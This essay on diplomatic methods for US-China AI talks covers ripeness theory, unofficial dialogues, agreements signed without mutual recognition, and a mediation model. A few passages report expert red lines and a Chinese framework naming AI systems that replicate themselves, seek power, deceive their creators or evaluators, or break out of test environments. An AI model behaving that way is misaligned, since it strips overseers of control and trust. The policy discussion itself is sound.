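Mandela and the British official had both concluded that fighting on would not bring victory. In *Ripeness revisited*, the political scientist I. William Zartman includes this conclusion in his definition of a ripe moment, when negotiation can begin. Both sides must see themselves in a "mutually hurting stalemate", a conflict that neither can win by escalating and that is painful to both, though not necessarily equally. They must also see a way out, meaning that each thinks a negotiated solution is possible and that the other is willing to look for one. Ripeness depends on what the parties believe, so a government that still expects to win a hopeless war is not ripe for negotiation, while one that wrongly thinks it is stuck may be.

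Ripeness explains only why talks start and does not guarantee that they will succeed. An agreement based only on shared pain is likely to collapse as soon as one side thinks it can win again.

Critics object that observers judge whether a moment was ripe by whether talks began, so nothing could count against the theory. Zartman's emphasis on belief partly answers this, because researchers can look for evidence of what leaders believe before any talks take place. But leaders have good reason to hide the belief that they can't win, since admitting it would weaken their position. Mandela's account of his own reasoning comes from an autobiography published in 1994, when he already knew the outcome. The theory can therefore be testable in principle but of little use to a diplomat deciding whether to make contact this month.

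Pruitt replaces the single ripe moment with readiness, which each side has in varying degrees. A party becomes readier as the conflict seems more hopeless, damaging or risky, as powerful outsiders press it to stop, and as it grows more optimistic that talks could produce an acceptable agreement. Open negotiation requires more readiness than secret contact, which explains why the South African government talked secretly for four years before negotiating openly. Readiness is hard to measure in advance, but treating it as a matter of degree helps explain why rivals might discuss one issue but not another.

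Neither Washington nor Beijing seems to see a hurting stalemate in AI. Trump thinks America is winning, and China's laboratories are catching up. This is discouraging if Zartman is right that preventing a conflict is harder than ending one that already hurts. But he also points out that the South African talks were driven more by fear of a coming catastrophe than by the casualties so far. Forecasts and near misses in AI could have a similar effect if leaders took them seriously. For now the two governments are ready to discuss a warning line, and their experts much more.

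### Unofficial talks from Pugwash to AI

Scientists kept talking during the Cold War when official negotiations were stuck. The Pugwash conferences began in 1957, when 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met as individuals in the Canadian village of Pugwash. In September 1962, when the two governments were deadlocked over how to verify a ban on nuclear tests, three American and three Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference proposed sealed automatic stations that would record tremors without foreign staff. In December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to accept three such stations on Soviet territory, an unusually quick move from unofficial proposal to official offer.

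Unofficial talks did not settle how many inspections the United States and the Soviet Union would allow each year to verify a nuclear test ban. The treaty they signed with Britain in 1963 avoided the question by leaving underground tests legal. Informal contact had even made the dispute worse. Private conversations between American and Soviet officials had led Khrushchev to believe that the United States would accept about three inspections a year, and he was angry when it asked for more. The Americans denied having offered this.

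Arguably the most influential unofficial AI talks are those between the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) count 14 rounds since October 2019. The participants are experts on technology and national security, including former officials on the American side. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, private foundations paid for the meetings, which took place in neutral countries. By the spring of 2024, the two teams had agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with the laws of war and operate under human oversight, and that humans must keep control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

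The two teams also found that they needed a glossary, but each wrote its own list instead of agreeing on common definitions. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) is one of the two lists. For the first six terms, the teams compared the definitions their own governments had published. This is not a shared vocabulary standard, but it lets a negotiator see where an apparent agreement on, say, "autonomy" would conceal a disagreement. That may be more useful than a vague definition both sides can accept.

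The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together scientists and a few governance experts from China and the West, who sign statements in their own names. They met in Oxford in 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, and in Shanghai in 2025. The Beijing meeting included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, and Xue Lan, who chairs the Chinese state's expert committee. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports that they recommended a set of red lines. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, these cover, among other things, AI systems that can replicate or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators. In Venice the scientists turned to enforcement and asked states to support independent audits and research on verification, according to the summary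 of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024).

Singapore's government hosts a third set of talks, with conferences on AI safety research in April 2025 and May 2026. Casper and Mindermann (2026) led the writing of the second conference's report, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed in their individual capacities, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, and of the British, Japanese and South Korean AI safety institutes. The list of contributors includes nobody from an American government body.

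These contributors agreed on research priorities, including tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, and ways to make openly released models harder to misuse. They also endorsed ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it. The report states that it is not a policy document and argues that sharing such research benefits every party with little or no competitive disadvantage. That is probably why so many competitors could contribute to it. They all want better tests, but they would disagree about limits on what the tested models may do.

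Companies have also used a private mediator, the Shaikh Group. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that scientists and policy experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023, in meetings the group arranged. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions. The two sides discussed AI risks and possible investment in safety research. They published no joint text, so outsiders can't compare what they said with any later official document.

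### Do unofficial talks influence governments?

The best evidence on unofficial talks, known as Track II, comes from an official who used them. Sarah Beran was the top China official on President Joe Biden's National Security Council after Beijing cut off military talks in 2022. She told NPR, in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), that her side floated ideas in unofficial dialogues about how the military talks might resume, then took those ideas back into formal negotiations. Biden and Xi agreed to restore the talks in 2023. Her account shows that a government can use Track II to test its own ideas with little risk, but not that the experts gave it any new ones.

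The main example on AI is the agreement Biden and Xi reached when they met in November 2024 that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had reached the same position months earlier, and a speaker at a Brookings (2025) event described the agreement as the presidents' endorsement of the teams' principle. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who took part in other unofficial talks on military AI, says that only years of quiet dialogue made the agreement possible.

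The order of events is consistent with the dialogue having influenced the presidents, but also with a simpler explanation, that they chose the commitment that required the smallest concession. The Pentagon had already promised in 2022 to keep a human "in the loop" for American nuclear decisions, so the dialogue can't have persuaded Washington in 2024. It may have helped Beijing to accept a public commitment, or reassured each government that the other meant roughly the same thing by it, but outsiders can't easily check. The teams had also agreed on human oversight of AI-enabled weapons in general, which the presidents did not adopt. If agreement between experts were what moved leaders, more of their agreements would probably have become official.

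Five years of unofficial talks did not produce a well-prepared official meeting. Ryan Hass, a former White House official who takes part in the Brookings dialogue, called the Biden administration's one formal AI session with China "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. His colleague R. David Edelman makes a more modest claim for Track II. He says officials rarely have time for a hundred hours of discussion or a 50-page study of each question, so experts can explore ideas that governments remain free to disown.

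The evidence that the scientists' dialogues influenced policy is weaker still. The Indian Express's *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* reports that China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which is official but non-binding guidance, lists models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments. These dangers closely resemble the IDAIS red lines, and Xue's two roles make a direct influence plausible. But researchers and companies in many countries were writing about the same dangers, so the list could have come from elsewhere. The clearest official response to the Singapore report has come from its host. Singaporean minister Josephine Teo called for an update at India's 2026 AI summit, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, and Singapore then produced one.

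All of these talks have a selection problem, because experts who favour cooperation are more likely to join. Suppose that a quarter of a country's experts favour cooperation on AI, and that 80% of them would join a dialogue with the rival, compared with 20% of the rest. Out of 100 experts, 20 supporters and 15 others would join, so supporters would make up 57% of the delegation but only 25% of the profession. Agreement between two such delegations is therefore weak evidence that their governments would agree. Organisers who want a productive meeting may add to this bias by not inviting people who would quarrel.

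Kimmel, a former American diplomat, polled two groups of experts for *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. One group had taken part in official US–China dialogues under Obama, Trump and Biden, and the other was involved in unofficial (Track II) work on AI safety. Both rated twelve possible topics for official talks from 1 to 5. They broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but the veterans of official talks thought only two topics had a better than even chance of productive dialogue, nuclear risk and using new AI models to fix vulnerabilities in open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic about nearly every topic.

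Selection may not be the whole explanation. Former negotiators have sat through many failed meetings and may underestimate how far Chinese views have changed since. Shanahan says he has recently heard Chinese participants argue, for the first time, that AI is too important not to discuss even though China is behind. But anyone planning an official agreement would be unwise to rely on the optimists alone, since the people who have to approve it will probably be more like the pessimists.

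Selection also weakens the effect of personal contact. Pruitt cites research suggesting that a good impression of someone spreads to his group mainly when he seems typical of it. An American who meets a thoughtful Chinese safety researcher may decide that the researcher is trustworthy without thinking any better of the Chinese government. The Chinese delegates often work for institutions close to the state, which makes them somewhat better evidence of what Beijing will tolerate. But for the same reason, Americans may wonder whether the delegates are free to say what they think.

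Organisers should still include moderates. Hume was one, and he gave Adams one of his routes to the British government. But Northern Ireland's go-betweens succeeded because they also reached armed groups and their leaders. An AI dialogue could do something similar by inviting people who regard safety talks as a Chinese delaying tactic or an American containment plan, along with the officials who would have to carry out an agreement. The sessions would be less pleasant and might produce no statement, but any agreement would be much better evidence of what governments could accept.

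Unofficial talks still need officials who will listen. Scott Kennedy, who runs such talks at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told NPR that they can gain time and lay groundwork but can't make up for a lack of leadership. Other participants complained that the Trump administration engages with them less than previous administrations did.

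## Signing the same rules without recognising one another

Officials who are willing to talk may still refuse to sign a document that treats the other side as a lawful government. Diplomats have found several ways around this, in which both sides accept the same duties but the form of the document lets each tell its supporters that it has conceded nothing about the other's status.

### Somewhere else to sign

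In the summer of 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were about to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and they wanted as many states as possible to join. But they did not all recognise the same governments. The Western powers did not recognise East Germany, and the Soviet Union did not recognise the Republic of China, the government Chiang Kai-shek had moved to Taiwan after losing the mainland to the Communists.

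A treaty's depositary keeps the original and receives each state's formal acceptance. A single depositary would have had to accept or refuse East Germany's signature on everyone's behalf. The text in the Centre for International Law's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* (1963) avoids this by naming all three founding powers as "Depositary Governments". Article III makes the treaty "open to all States for signature", and a government could join through Washington, London or Moscow. In *Some Considerations Regarding the Function of the Depositary*, the German lawyer Frowein (1967) thought this was clearly meant to spare each depositary from dealing with a government it did not recognise, while letting any government that one of the three recognised join.

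The device nearly failed before anyone used it. On 25 July the chief American negotiator, Averell Harriman, gave the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, a letter on how unrecognised governments might join. Gromyko replied with a letter rejecting Chiang. Harriman reported in *Telegram 333 from Moscow, July 25* that he begged Gromyko to take it back, because Chiang had strong support in the Senate, which had to approve the treaty. Harriman said that if he kept the letter, he would have to write one refusing Communist China. Gromyko explained that there were degrees of non-recognition. Moscow had no diplomatic relations with Franco's Spain but accepted that Spain had a government. It did not accept that Chiang's government existed.

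Both men took their letters back and settled the matter orally. The Soviet Union would refuse Chiang's ratification, the United States could accept it, and Moscow would not publicly dispute the American decision. Washington could likewise refuse ratifications from governments it rejected. Harriman wanted East Germany to join because a ban without it would be less complete, provided that its joining did not affect the question of recognition.

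In his *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, President Kennedy (1963) could then assure senators that joining would "in no way accord or even imply recognition" of any regime. He also said that the negotiators had been told not to make the agreement depend on any other understanding, and had reached no such understanding. This is hard to reconcile with the conversation in Moscow, unless a promise to disagree quietly doesn't count as an understanding.

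East Germany signed in Moscow that August. When the Soviet Union sent Britain a list of signatories, Britain rejected the entry for East Germany because it did not recognise it as a sovereign state, according to The Press' *Test-Ban Signing* (1963). West Germany signed too, and its government announced that this implied no Western recognition of East Germany. Some governments denied that East Germany had become a party to the treaty. Frowein thought they were wrong, because the three founders had agreed on the purpose of having several depositaries and anyone who joined their treaty had accepted the arrangement. The American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, was vaguer, telling senators that the United States might well consider an East German test a violation of a "unilateral" obligation.

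Article I required every party to prevent and refrain from nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and from any other explosion that spread radioactive debris beyond its borders. Western governments lost nothing in practice by ignoring East Germany's signature. But they also had little need to deal with East Germany because the treaty, as Kennedy stressed, banned only tests "that we ourselves can police". If inspectors had needed East German visas, ignoring the signature would have been much harder. Having several depositaries also can't attract a government that doesn't want to join. France and Communist China stayed out, and both later tested in the atmosphere.

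### Promising a third party, or signing on another page

In 1980 Iran was holding 52 Americans hostage and refused to negotiate with the United States directly. The two governments asked Algeria to be an intermediary. Their agreement, the Algiers Accords, consists mainly of two declarations by Algeria. Trans-Lex's text of the *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981) begins with the "formal adherences" Algeria had received from each side. On that basis the Algerian government "now declares that the following interdependent commitments have been made".

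Iran could therefore say that it had dealt with Algeria, and that the Americans had accepted the four points set by its parliament. The Americans could say that they had paid no ransom, because the money was Iran's own, which they had frozen after the embassy seizure. Strictly, this was a refusal to deal rather than non-recognition, because the Americans did not deny that Iran had a government.

A promise made through Algeria was no more believable than one made directly, so the accords relied on an exchange in which neither side could easily cheat. The United States moved Iranian assets into an account in the name of Algeria's central bank. Once the account held $7.955 billion, Iran had to let the hostages leave. When Algeria certified that they had left safely, its central bank would release the money. If the Americans cancelled and 72 hours passed without a certificate, or if Iran cancelled,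 the money would go back to the United States. Of the $7.955 billion, $3.667 billion went to repay bank loans and $1.418 billion stayed in the account to cover further debts and disputes. Iran received the remaining $2.87 billion at once.

The accords also created a tribunal for claims by each country's citizens and companies against the other government. Each government appointed three of its nine members, and those six chose the other three. Winners could enforce awards in the courts of any country, and Iran had to keep a security account topped up to pay them. The hostages left on 20 January 1981, and the tribunal, in The Hague, went on to decide thousands of claims. The two governments remained enemies throughout, but the accords gave them duties they could carry out anyway.

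South Vietnam had a more awkward problem in 1973, because its president, Nguyen Van Thieu, refused to recognise the Provisional Revolutionary Government (PRG), the rival government that the Communists had set up in the South. The United States and South Vietnam had to negotiate an end to the war with North Vietnam and the PRG. The four parties had already spent weeks arguing about the shape of the conference table, because a round one would have made the PRG look like an equal.

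CVCE's *Agreement on Ending the War and Restoring Peace in Vietnam* (1973) shows that the negotiators wrote two versions of the agreement. All four parties signed one version, which calls the two rivals in the South "the two South Vietnamese parties". The American and South Vietnamese ministers signed on one page, and the ministers of North Vietnam and the Provisional Revolutionary Government (PRG) signed on another. The PRG's name appears beside its signature but nowhere in the articles. Only the United States and North Vietnam signed the second version. Its preamble gives both allies' full names and says that each signatory acts "with the concurrence of" its ally. This version was to take effect only once the parties had signed both documents.

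Henry Kissinger, the US negotiator, asked his North Vietnamese counterpart, Le Duc Tho, why they needed a two-party document. Tho replied that they could say some things in it that they could not say in the four-party one, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Thieu could say that he had not signed a text that described the PRG as a government. The PRG could point to a peace agreement that both its foreign minister and Thieu's had signed. Thieu still signed only after President Nixon told him that the United States would go ahead without him if necessary.

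Washington and Hanoi carried out the duties that depended on them fairly well. American troops left within about 60 days, and North Vietnam and the PRG returned American prisoners in stages as the troops withdrew. The remaining duties required the two southern rivals to work together. They were to set up a National Council that would organise elections and decide everything unanimously, and a joint military commission that would settle which areas each side controlled. Kissinger had asked Tho how the rivals' officers were supposed to settle this. When Tho said they could discuss the criteria on the spot, Kissinger replied that his impression was they would not agree immediately.

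They never set up the National Council. Fighting continued and grew worse in parts of the South, as DocsTeach's *Paris Peace Accords* records, and North Vietnam took Saigon in April 1975. North Vietnam wanted the whole country and American help for Thieu was shrinking, so the separate pages did not cause the collapse. But they had let the two rivals sign without settling whether they could coexist, and the council could not work until they settled that.

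The Black Sea Grain Initiative of 2022 separated the signatures even more completely. Russia's invasion had trapped millions of tonnes of grain in Ukrainian ports, and Ukraine would not sign anything with Russia. In Istanbul on 22 July, Ukraine signed one document with Turkey and the UN, and Russia signed a matching one with them. Lawyers call these mirror texts. Ukraine could say that it owed its obligations to Turkey and the UN and had agreed to nothing with Russia, while Russia could present itself as helping to feed poorer countries.

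Russia and Ukraine both promised not to attack the merchant ships or port facilities taking part. Although the two governments would not sign the same document, their inspectors worked with Turkish and UN inspectors near Istanbul to check that the ships carrying the grain were not also carrying weapons. Joint inspection worked because the task was narrow, the ships were inspected outside the war zone, and either side could see for itself what was in the hold.

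Russian missiles hit the port of Odesa the day after the signing. Even so, almost 33 million tonnes of food left Ukraine in about a year, in more than 1,000 voyages. Ukraine accused the Russian inspectors of working slowly on purpose. Russia suspended its participation for a few days in the autumn of 2022 and let the arrangement lapse on 17 July 2023, complaining that promises about its food and fertiliser exports had not been kept. The initiative ran for fixed periods that either side could decline to extend. This probably made it easier to sign, but it also gave Russia a threat to use at every renewal.

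### Writing the disagreement into the text

The United States and the Taliban signed an agreement in Doha on 29 February 2020. The Taliban insisted on calling itself the Islamic Emirate of Afghanistan, the name of the government that American forces had overthrown in 2001. The agreement's title uses that name but adds "which is not recognized by the United States as a state", and the text repeats this wording throughout. The Taliban could therefore sign under the name it wanted, while the United States could say that it had denied the claim to statehood.

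The United States agreed to withdraw all its forces within 14 months. In return, the Taliban promised to stop groups such as al-Qaeda from using Afghan territory to threaten the United States and its allies, and to begin talks with other Afghans. The agreement also provided for the release of up to 5,000 Taliban prisoners, most of them held by the Afghan government, which had not signed it. The Afghan president, Ashraf Ghani, objected that he had made no such promise, but he eventually gave way under American pressure.

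The Taliban mostly stopped attacking American troops but continued to attack Afghan ones. It took Kabul on 15 August 2021, before the last Americans had left. A year later an American drone killed al-Qaeda's leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, in a house in the city, and each side accused the other of breaking the agreement. The disclaimer succeeded legally, since nobody could argue that the signature had amounted to recognition, but it did not protect the government that Washington did recognise.

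Antarctica's claimants needed a different formula because they disagreed about land. By the 1950s seven countries claimed parts of the continent, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union rejected these claims while reserving the right to make their own. Any station, flag or expedition could count as evidence of ownership, so every government had a reason to object to the others' scientists.

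The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 lets countries with rival territorial claims agree to the same rules without settling those claims. Under Article IV, nothing done while the treaty is in force can "constitute a basis for asserting, supporting or denying a claim to territorial sovereignty". No country may make a new claim or enlarge an old one, and signing does not mean giving up a claim or accepting anyone else's. Argentine and British ministers can therefore each tell voters that the same land belongs to their country.

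Once a presence in Antarctica could no longer strengthen a territorial claim, the parties could agree on strict rules. They banned military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions on the continent, and allowed each other's observers to inspect any station at any time. The treaty is still in force, and Britain and Argentina both stayed in it when they fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982. It probably helped that Antarctica had no permanent population to govern and little that anybody could profitably extract. Freezing a dispute works best when the parties lose little by waiting. A government that expects to be far stronger in five years will gladly accept a freeze, but its rival may expect to lose ground while the freeze lasts.

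Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization (WTO) as a customs territory rather than as a state. The government in Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and opposes its entry into any organisation whose members are states. But the WTO's founding agreement also admits a "separate customs territory possessing full autonomy" in its foreign trade, a category that covers Hong Kong as well. Taiwan joined on 1 January 2002 as the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu, or Chinese Taipei for short, three weeks after China. Members had understood for years that China would join first.

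Beijing could say that one of its territories had joined a trade body under a name that didn't imply statehood, while Taiwan could say that it was a full member with its own delegation. Taiwan accepted the same obligations on tariffs and subsidies as other members and gained the same right to sue, which it has used against Canada and India, among others. Beijing has since quarrelled over the titles of Taiwanese officials in WTO documents, but Taiwan's membership doesn't depend on Beijing's goodwill.

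Taiwan was invited each year from 2009 to 2016 to attend the World Health Organization's annual assembly as an observer called Chinese Taipei. No invitation came in 2017, after Tsai Ing-wen, whom Beijing distrusted, had taken office as president in May 2016. A neutral name is much safer when the organisation's own rules give the party using it a right to stay.

### Does dealing with a party make it legitimate?

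Thieu, the West German government and Chiang's friends in the Senate had much the same worry, that when a respected government signs a document with an outcast, onlookers may decide the outcast is a government too. The outcast's leaders can show photographs of the signing at home and use them to ask other countries for recognition. If the outcast got to the table by violence, other groups may copy its method. And where two parties claim to speak for the same people, one party's gain in standing is the other's loss. Pruitt argued that such fears are one reason enemies often prefer to meet in secret.

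The usual reply is that contact and recognition are separate acts. G. R. Berridge's *Talking to the Enemy* (1994) describes the channels that states without diplomatic relations use, such as intermediaries, special envoys and the embassies of friendly countries. American and Chinese ambassadors held talks in Geneva and Warsaw from 1955, more than two decades before Washington recognised the People's Republic. Writers on "engagement without recognition" extend the argument to breakaway territories. James Ker-Lindsay, for instance, holds that recognition in law depends on a state's intention, so a government can deal extensively with such a territory as long as it makes clear that it does not mean to recognise it. Harriman made the point more bluntly in 1963, when he told Gromyko that joining the test ban would not enhance any regime, because each already had whatever standing it had.

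The later history of these cases fits the reply fairly well. Britain and the United States recognised East Germany only in 1973 and 1974, after West Germany had made its own treaty with it, so East Germany's signature in Moscow doesn't seem to have hurried them. Taiwan has been in the WTO for more than two decades, and in that time the number of countries that recognise it fell from about 27 to 12 by early 2024. If membership under a neutral name conferred statehood, that number should have risen. China's growing wealth explains most of the fall, so this is evidence only that any legitimising effect was small.

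Afghanistan is the hard case for the reply. As it predicts, the United States did not recognise the Taliban by signing the Doha agreement. But the world's strongest military power had negotiated its withdrawal with the insurgents and left the elected government out of the talks. A soldier deciding whether to go on fighting for Kabul is unlikely to have been reassured that the agreement's title denied the Taliban recognition. People still dispute how much the agreement contributed to the government's collapse, compared with corruption and the withdrawal itself. But the objection was always partly about morale and prestige, which a theory of legal intention doesn't address.

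Recognition can also be what a party wants. Georgia offered the people of Abkhazia, a region that broke away from it in the 1990s, identity and travel documents that did not mention Georgian citizenship. The Abkhaz authorities rejected them because accepting any papers from Georgia would have weakened their claim to independence. Careful wording cannot resolve a dispute when one side insists on recognition and the other has ruled it out.

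*Bargaining with the Devil* (2010), by the Harvard negotiation scholar Robert Mnookin, treats giving an adversary legitimacy as one of several drawbacks of negotiating. Mnookin advises leaders to ask what each side's interests are, what each can do without a deal, whether some deal would be better, what they would lose by negotiating, including in reputation and precedent, and whether the other side would carry the deal out. He thinks leaders who act for others should lean towards negotiating, but he allows exceptions and defends Winston Churchill's refusal to explore peace terms with Hitler in May 1940. Churchill feared that if the British learned their government had asked about terms, and the terms were bad, they would no longer have the will to fight on. Even a secret inquiry with every possible disclaimer would have carried that risk.

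Mnookin's approach seems better than either general rule. A disclaimer can easily deal with the legal consequences of signing. The other consequences depend mainly on who else claims the same seat and what they lose. Harriman could be relaxed about East Germany because West Germany was rich, secure and at no risk of collapsing over a signature, whereas Ghani's government had none of these advantages.

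### Taiwan and sanctioned companies in AI agreements

Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and American AI developers depend on them. But Taiwan has had no seat at the UN since 1971, when the General Assembly gave China's place to Beijing, and it is not a member of the International Telecommunication Union. If governments ever limited frontier AI by tracking the chips it needs, most records of who bought them would be in Taiwan, which could not sign a UN treaty on those chips.

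Taiwan has already joined one international AI initiative under a neutral name. It takes part in the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), whose members are called "economies", as Chinese Taipei, alongside the United States and China. In 2025 APEC leaders adopted a voluntary AI initiative for 2026 to 2030. It mostly covers skills, infrastructure and shared growth, so Beijing conceded very little by accepting Taiwan's inclusion. Beijing might well object to the same arrangement for a binding standard, under which Taiwan would receive reports or send inspectors.

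Nuclear inspection is a more useful precedent, although applying it to AI is an inference. Taiwan lost its place in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) after it left the UN, but inspectors kept visiting its reactors under an arrangement that includes the United States. The IAEA describes its relations with the Taiwanese authorities as non-governmental. Checks on chip sales could work similarly, with the United States responsible for Taiwan's compliance and a technical body carrying out the inspections. Taiwan would have to follow the rules without having a vote. China would have to accept the United States, its rival, as the guarantor. It might find that easier than treating Taiwan as a state, and perhaps easier still if nobody asked it to accept the arrangement in writing.

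Hailsham, the British negotiator in 1963, suggested that an unrecognised government might instead declare that it would observe the test ban, without becoming a party to the treaty or voting on amendments. Taiwan could make such a declaration about an AI standard now. The drawback, again an inference, is that other parties would owe it nothing in return.

American sanctions on Chinese companies create a different obstacle, because Americans may not be legally allowed to share technology with them. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put the telecommunications company Huawei on its Entity List, which bars exporters from sending listed organisations controlled goods or technology without a licence. American engineers who sat with Huawei's staff on technical standards committees feared that explaining a design in a meeting might count as an illegal export, and some stopped contributing. In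 June 2020 the department allowed American companies to share certain technology with Huawei without a licence to develop standards. It extended the exception to other listed organisations in 2022.

The exception, like the disclaimer in Doha, left the accusation in place while allowing one defined kind of dealing. It should help American and listed Chinese companies write a common AI test if a recognised standards body runs the work, although whether a particular exchange qualifies would depend on the technology involved. It would not let an American company send restricted chips to a listed laboratory so that both could run the test on the same hardware. If a project releases only public research, people can also take part in their own names, as Huawei's researchers did in the Singapore report on AI safety, so no company has to accept another as a partner.

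## What a mediator adds, and when

Algeria helped Iran and the United States by receiving promises that neither would make to the other directly. A mediator can also help much earlier, while the two sides are still hiding how strong they are. In Fearon's explanation of war, a country that looks weak but has a secret weapon can't prove it has one, so its rival demands too much. It isn't obvious why a mediator would help here, since it hasn't seen the weapon and can't force anyone to accept a proposal, and the country has much the same reasons to lie to it as to its rival.

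*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) shows that a mediator who cannot enforce a decision can still prevent conflicts that direct talks would not, as long as the mediator hears each side in private and keeps some of what they say confidential. In the paper's model, such a mediator does exactly as well as an arbitrator who can enforce a decision.

### Keeping a weak side's secret

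Two sides are disputing a prize worth 1. Each is either strong or weak, and knows only its own strength. If the talks fail, they fight, which destroys part of the prize. The model allows a range of values, but in this example 0.8 of the prize survives a fight and a strong side takes 90% of that from a weak one. A strong side that fights a weak one therefore gets 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the weak side gets 0.08. Two sides of equal strength get 0.4 each. Both sides know that each has a 0.6 chance of being strong.

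A strong side would refuse an even split. Knowing nothing about its rival, it can expect 0.528 from a fight (0.4 × 0.72 + 0.6 × 0.4), which is more than the 0.5 it would get from the split. The mediator therefore asks each side privately whether it is strong, and both sides know how the mediator will use the answers.

| The two sides | How often this happens | What the mediator does |
|---|---|---|
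| Both weak | 16% | Proposes 50/50 |
| One strong, one weak | 48% | Proposes 72/28 about 79% of the time and 50/50 otherwise |
| Both strong | 36% | Proposes 50/50 about 31% of the time and otherwise gives up |

Under this rule, each side does best by telling the truth and accepting whatever the mediator proposes. The talks fail only when two strong sides meet and the mediator gives up, which happens in about 25% of cases (0.36 × 0.69).

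The puzzling part is that a strong side accepts 50/50, since it would refuse if it knew that its rival was weak. Take 1,000 strong sides. About 600 of them face a strong rival, and 188 of these hear a 50/50 proposal. The other 400 face a weak rival, and 86 of these hear the same proposal. A strong side that hears "50/50" therefore puts the chance that its rival is weak at 31.25%. Fighting is then worth

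0.3125 × 0.72 + 0.6875 × 0.40 = 0.225 + 0.275 = 0.5,

which is exactly what the mediator proposes, so the strong side is just willing to accept. When it hears 72/28 it knows that its rival is weak, but then the proposal already gives it everything it could expect from a fight.

Weak sides admit their weakness because the mediator is willing to give up. A weak side that admits its weakness has an expected payoff of about 0.396. One that claims to be strong does better against a weak rival but often ends up fighting a strong one, so its expected payoff is also about 0.396. If the mediator never gave up, the expected payoff from lying would be about 0.57, and every weak side would claim to be strong. To prevent this, the mediator has to give up on many pairs of strong sides that would both have been happy with an even split.

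In direct talks, a weak side has to admit its weakness to its rival, which will then take a 0.72 share every time. Honesty gets the weak side only 0.368 on average, less than it would with a mediator, so talks between two sides that both claim to be strong have to break down more often to deter lying (87% of the time instead of 69%). Even at their best, direct talks fail in about 31% of all cases, compared with 25% for mediated talks.

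An arbitrator would give the strong side about 0.67 in every unequal pair. A mediator can't propose this, because the strong side would realise that its rival was weak and fight for 0.72. But the mediator's mixture of 72/28 and 50/50 also gives the strong side 0.67 on average. Each side therefore expects the same from both procedures, and the procedures fail equally often.

With these numbers, a mediator improves on direct talks only if the chance of being strong is between about 52% and 69%. Above that range, two strong sides are so common that everyone accepts an even split anyway. Below it, the mediator can do no better than reveal who is weak, which the sides could do themselves. Mediation helps in more cases when fighting is very destructive.

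### A hidden lead in AI

In AI, "strength" could be an undisclosed lead, such as models that a country's laboratories have built but not released. The "fight" would be an unrestrained race, which would destroy part of what both sides hoped to gain, and the "split" might be a division of computing power or of the profits from AI. If China's laboratories were further behind than they looked, its government would not admit this to Washington, which would then demand more. It might admit it to a mediator that sometimes proposed equal limits anyway. An American government with a real lead would accept those limits because the Chinese might have a secret lead of their own.

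A mediator that keeps each government's claims from the other also reduces the danger if talks fail. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that racing teams take less care when they know how close their rivals are. Governments that told each other directly how strong they were and still failed to agree would be left with that knowledge, whereas if a mediator gave up, each would learn only that the other had also claimed to be strong.

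But the model has only two parties, while an AI agreement may need several governments and a handful of companies. The model's mediator is impartial and has no information of its own. It must also be able to commit to giving up, because otherwise, Hörner and colleagues argue, mediation may work no better than direct talks. This is a problem for AI, because the people most eager to mediate would probably be those most afraid of an uncontrolled race, and walking away from two governments that would both sign is the hardest thing to ask of them. Experienced mediators recognise the problem. The *Mediation Process Matrix*, a guide from the Swiss peace research institute swisspeace, warns that parties may take advantage of a mediator for whom leaving is never an option.

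The model also ends when the parties accept a proposal. It deals with hidden strength but not with Fearon's commitment problem, so it doesn't help a government that expects its rival to be much stronger next year. And because mediation in the model gives strong sides more, it could encourage governments to become strong before mediation starts. But Meirowitz and colleagues later used the same model and concluded that mediation which hides weakness is the one way of settling disputes that would not lead states to arm more heavily.

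*Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) tested the model with 144 people, mostly students. If a pair fought, 70% of the prize survived and a strong player took all of it. Players sent messages about their strength either to each other or to a computer that followed the best possible mediation rule, which the experimenters showed to everyone. When half the players were strong, weak players admitted their weakness 57% of the time to the computer and 31% of the time to each other, so privacy made people more honest. But agreements were no more frequent, although the theory predicted that 87.5% of pairs would reach agreement through the computer. When another participant mediated, the agreement rate was about eight percentage points lower than in direct talks.

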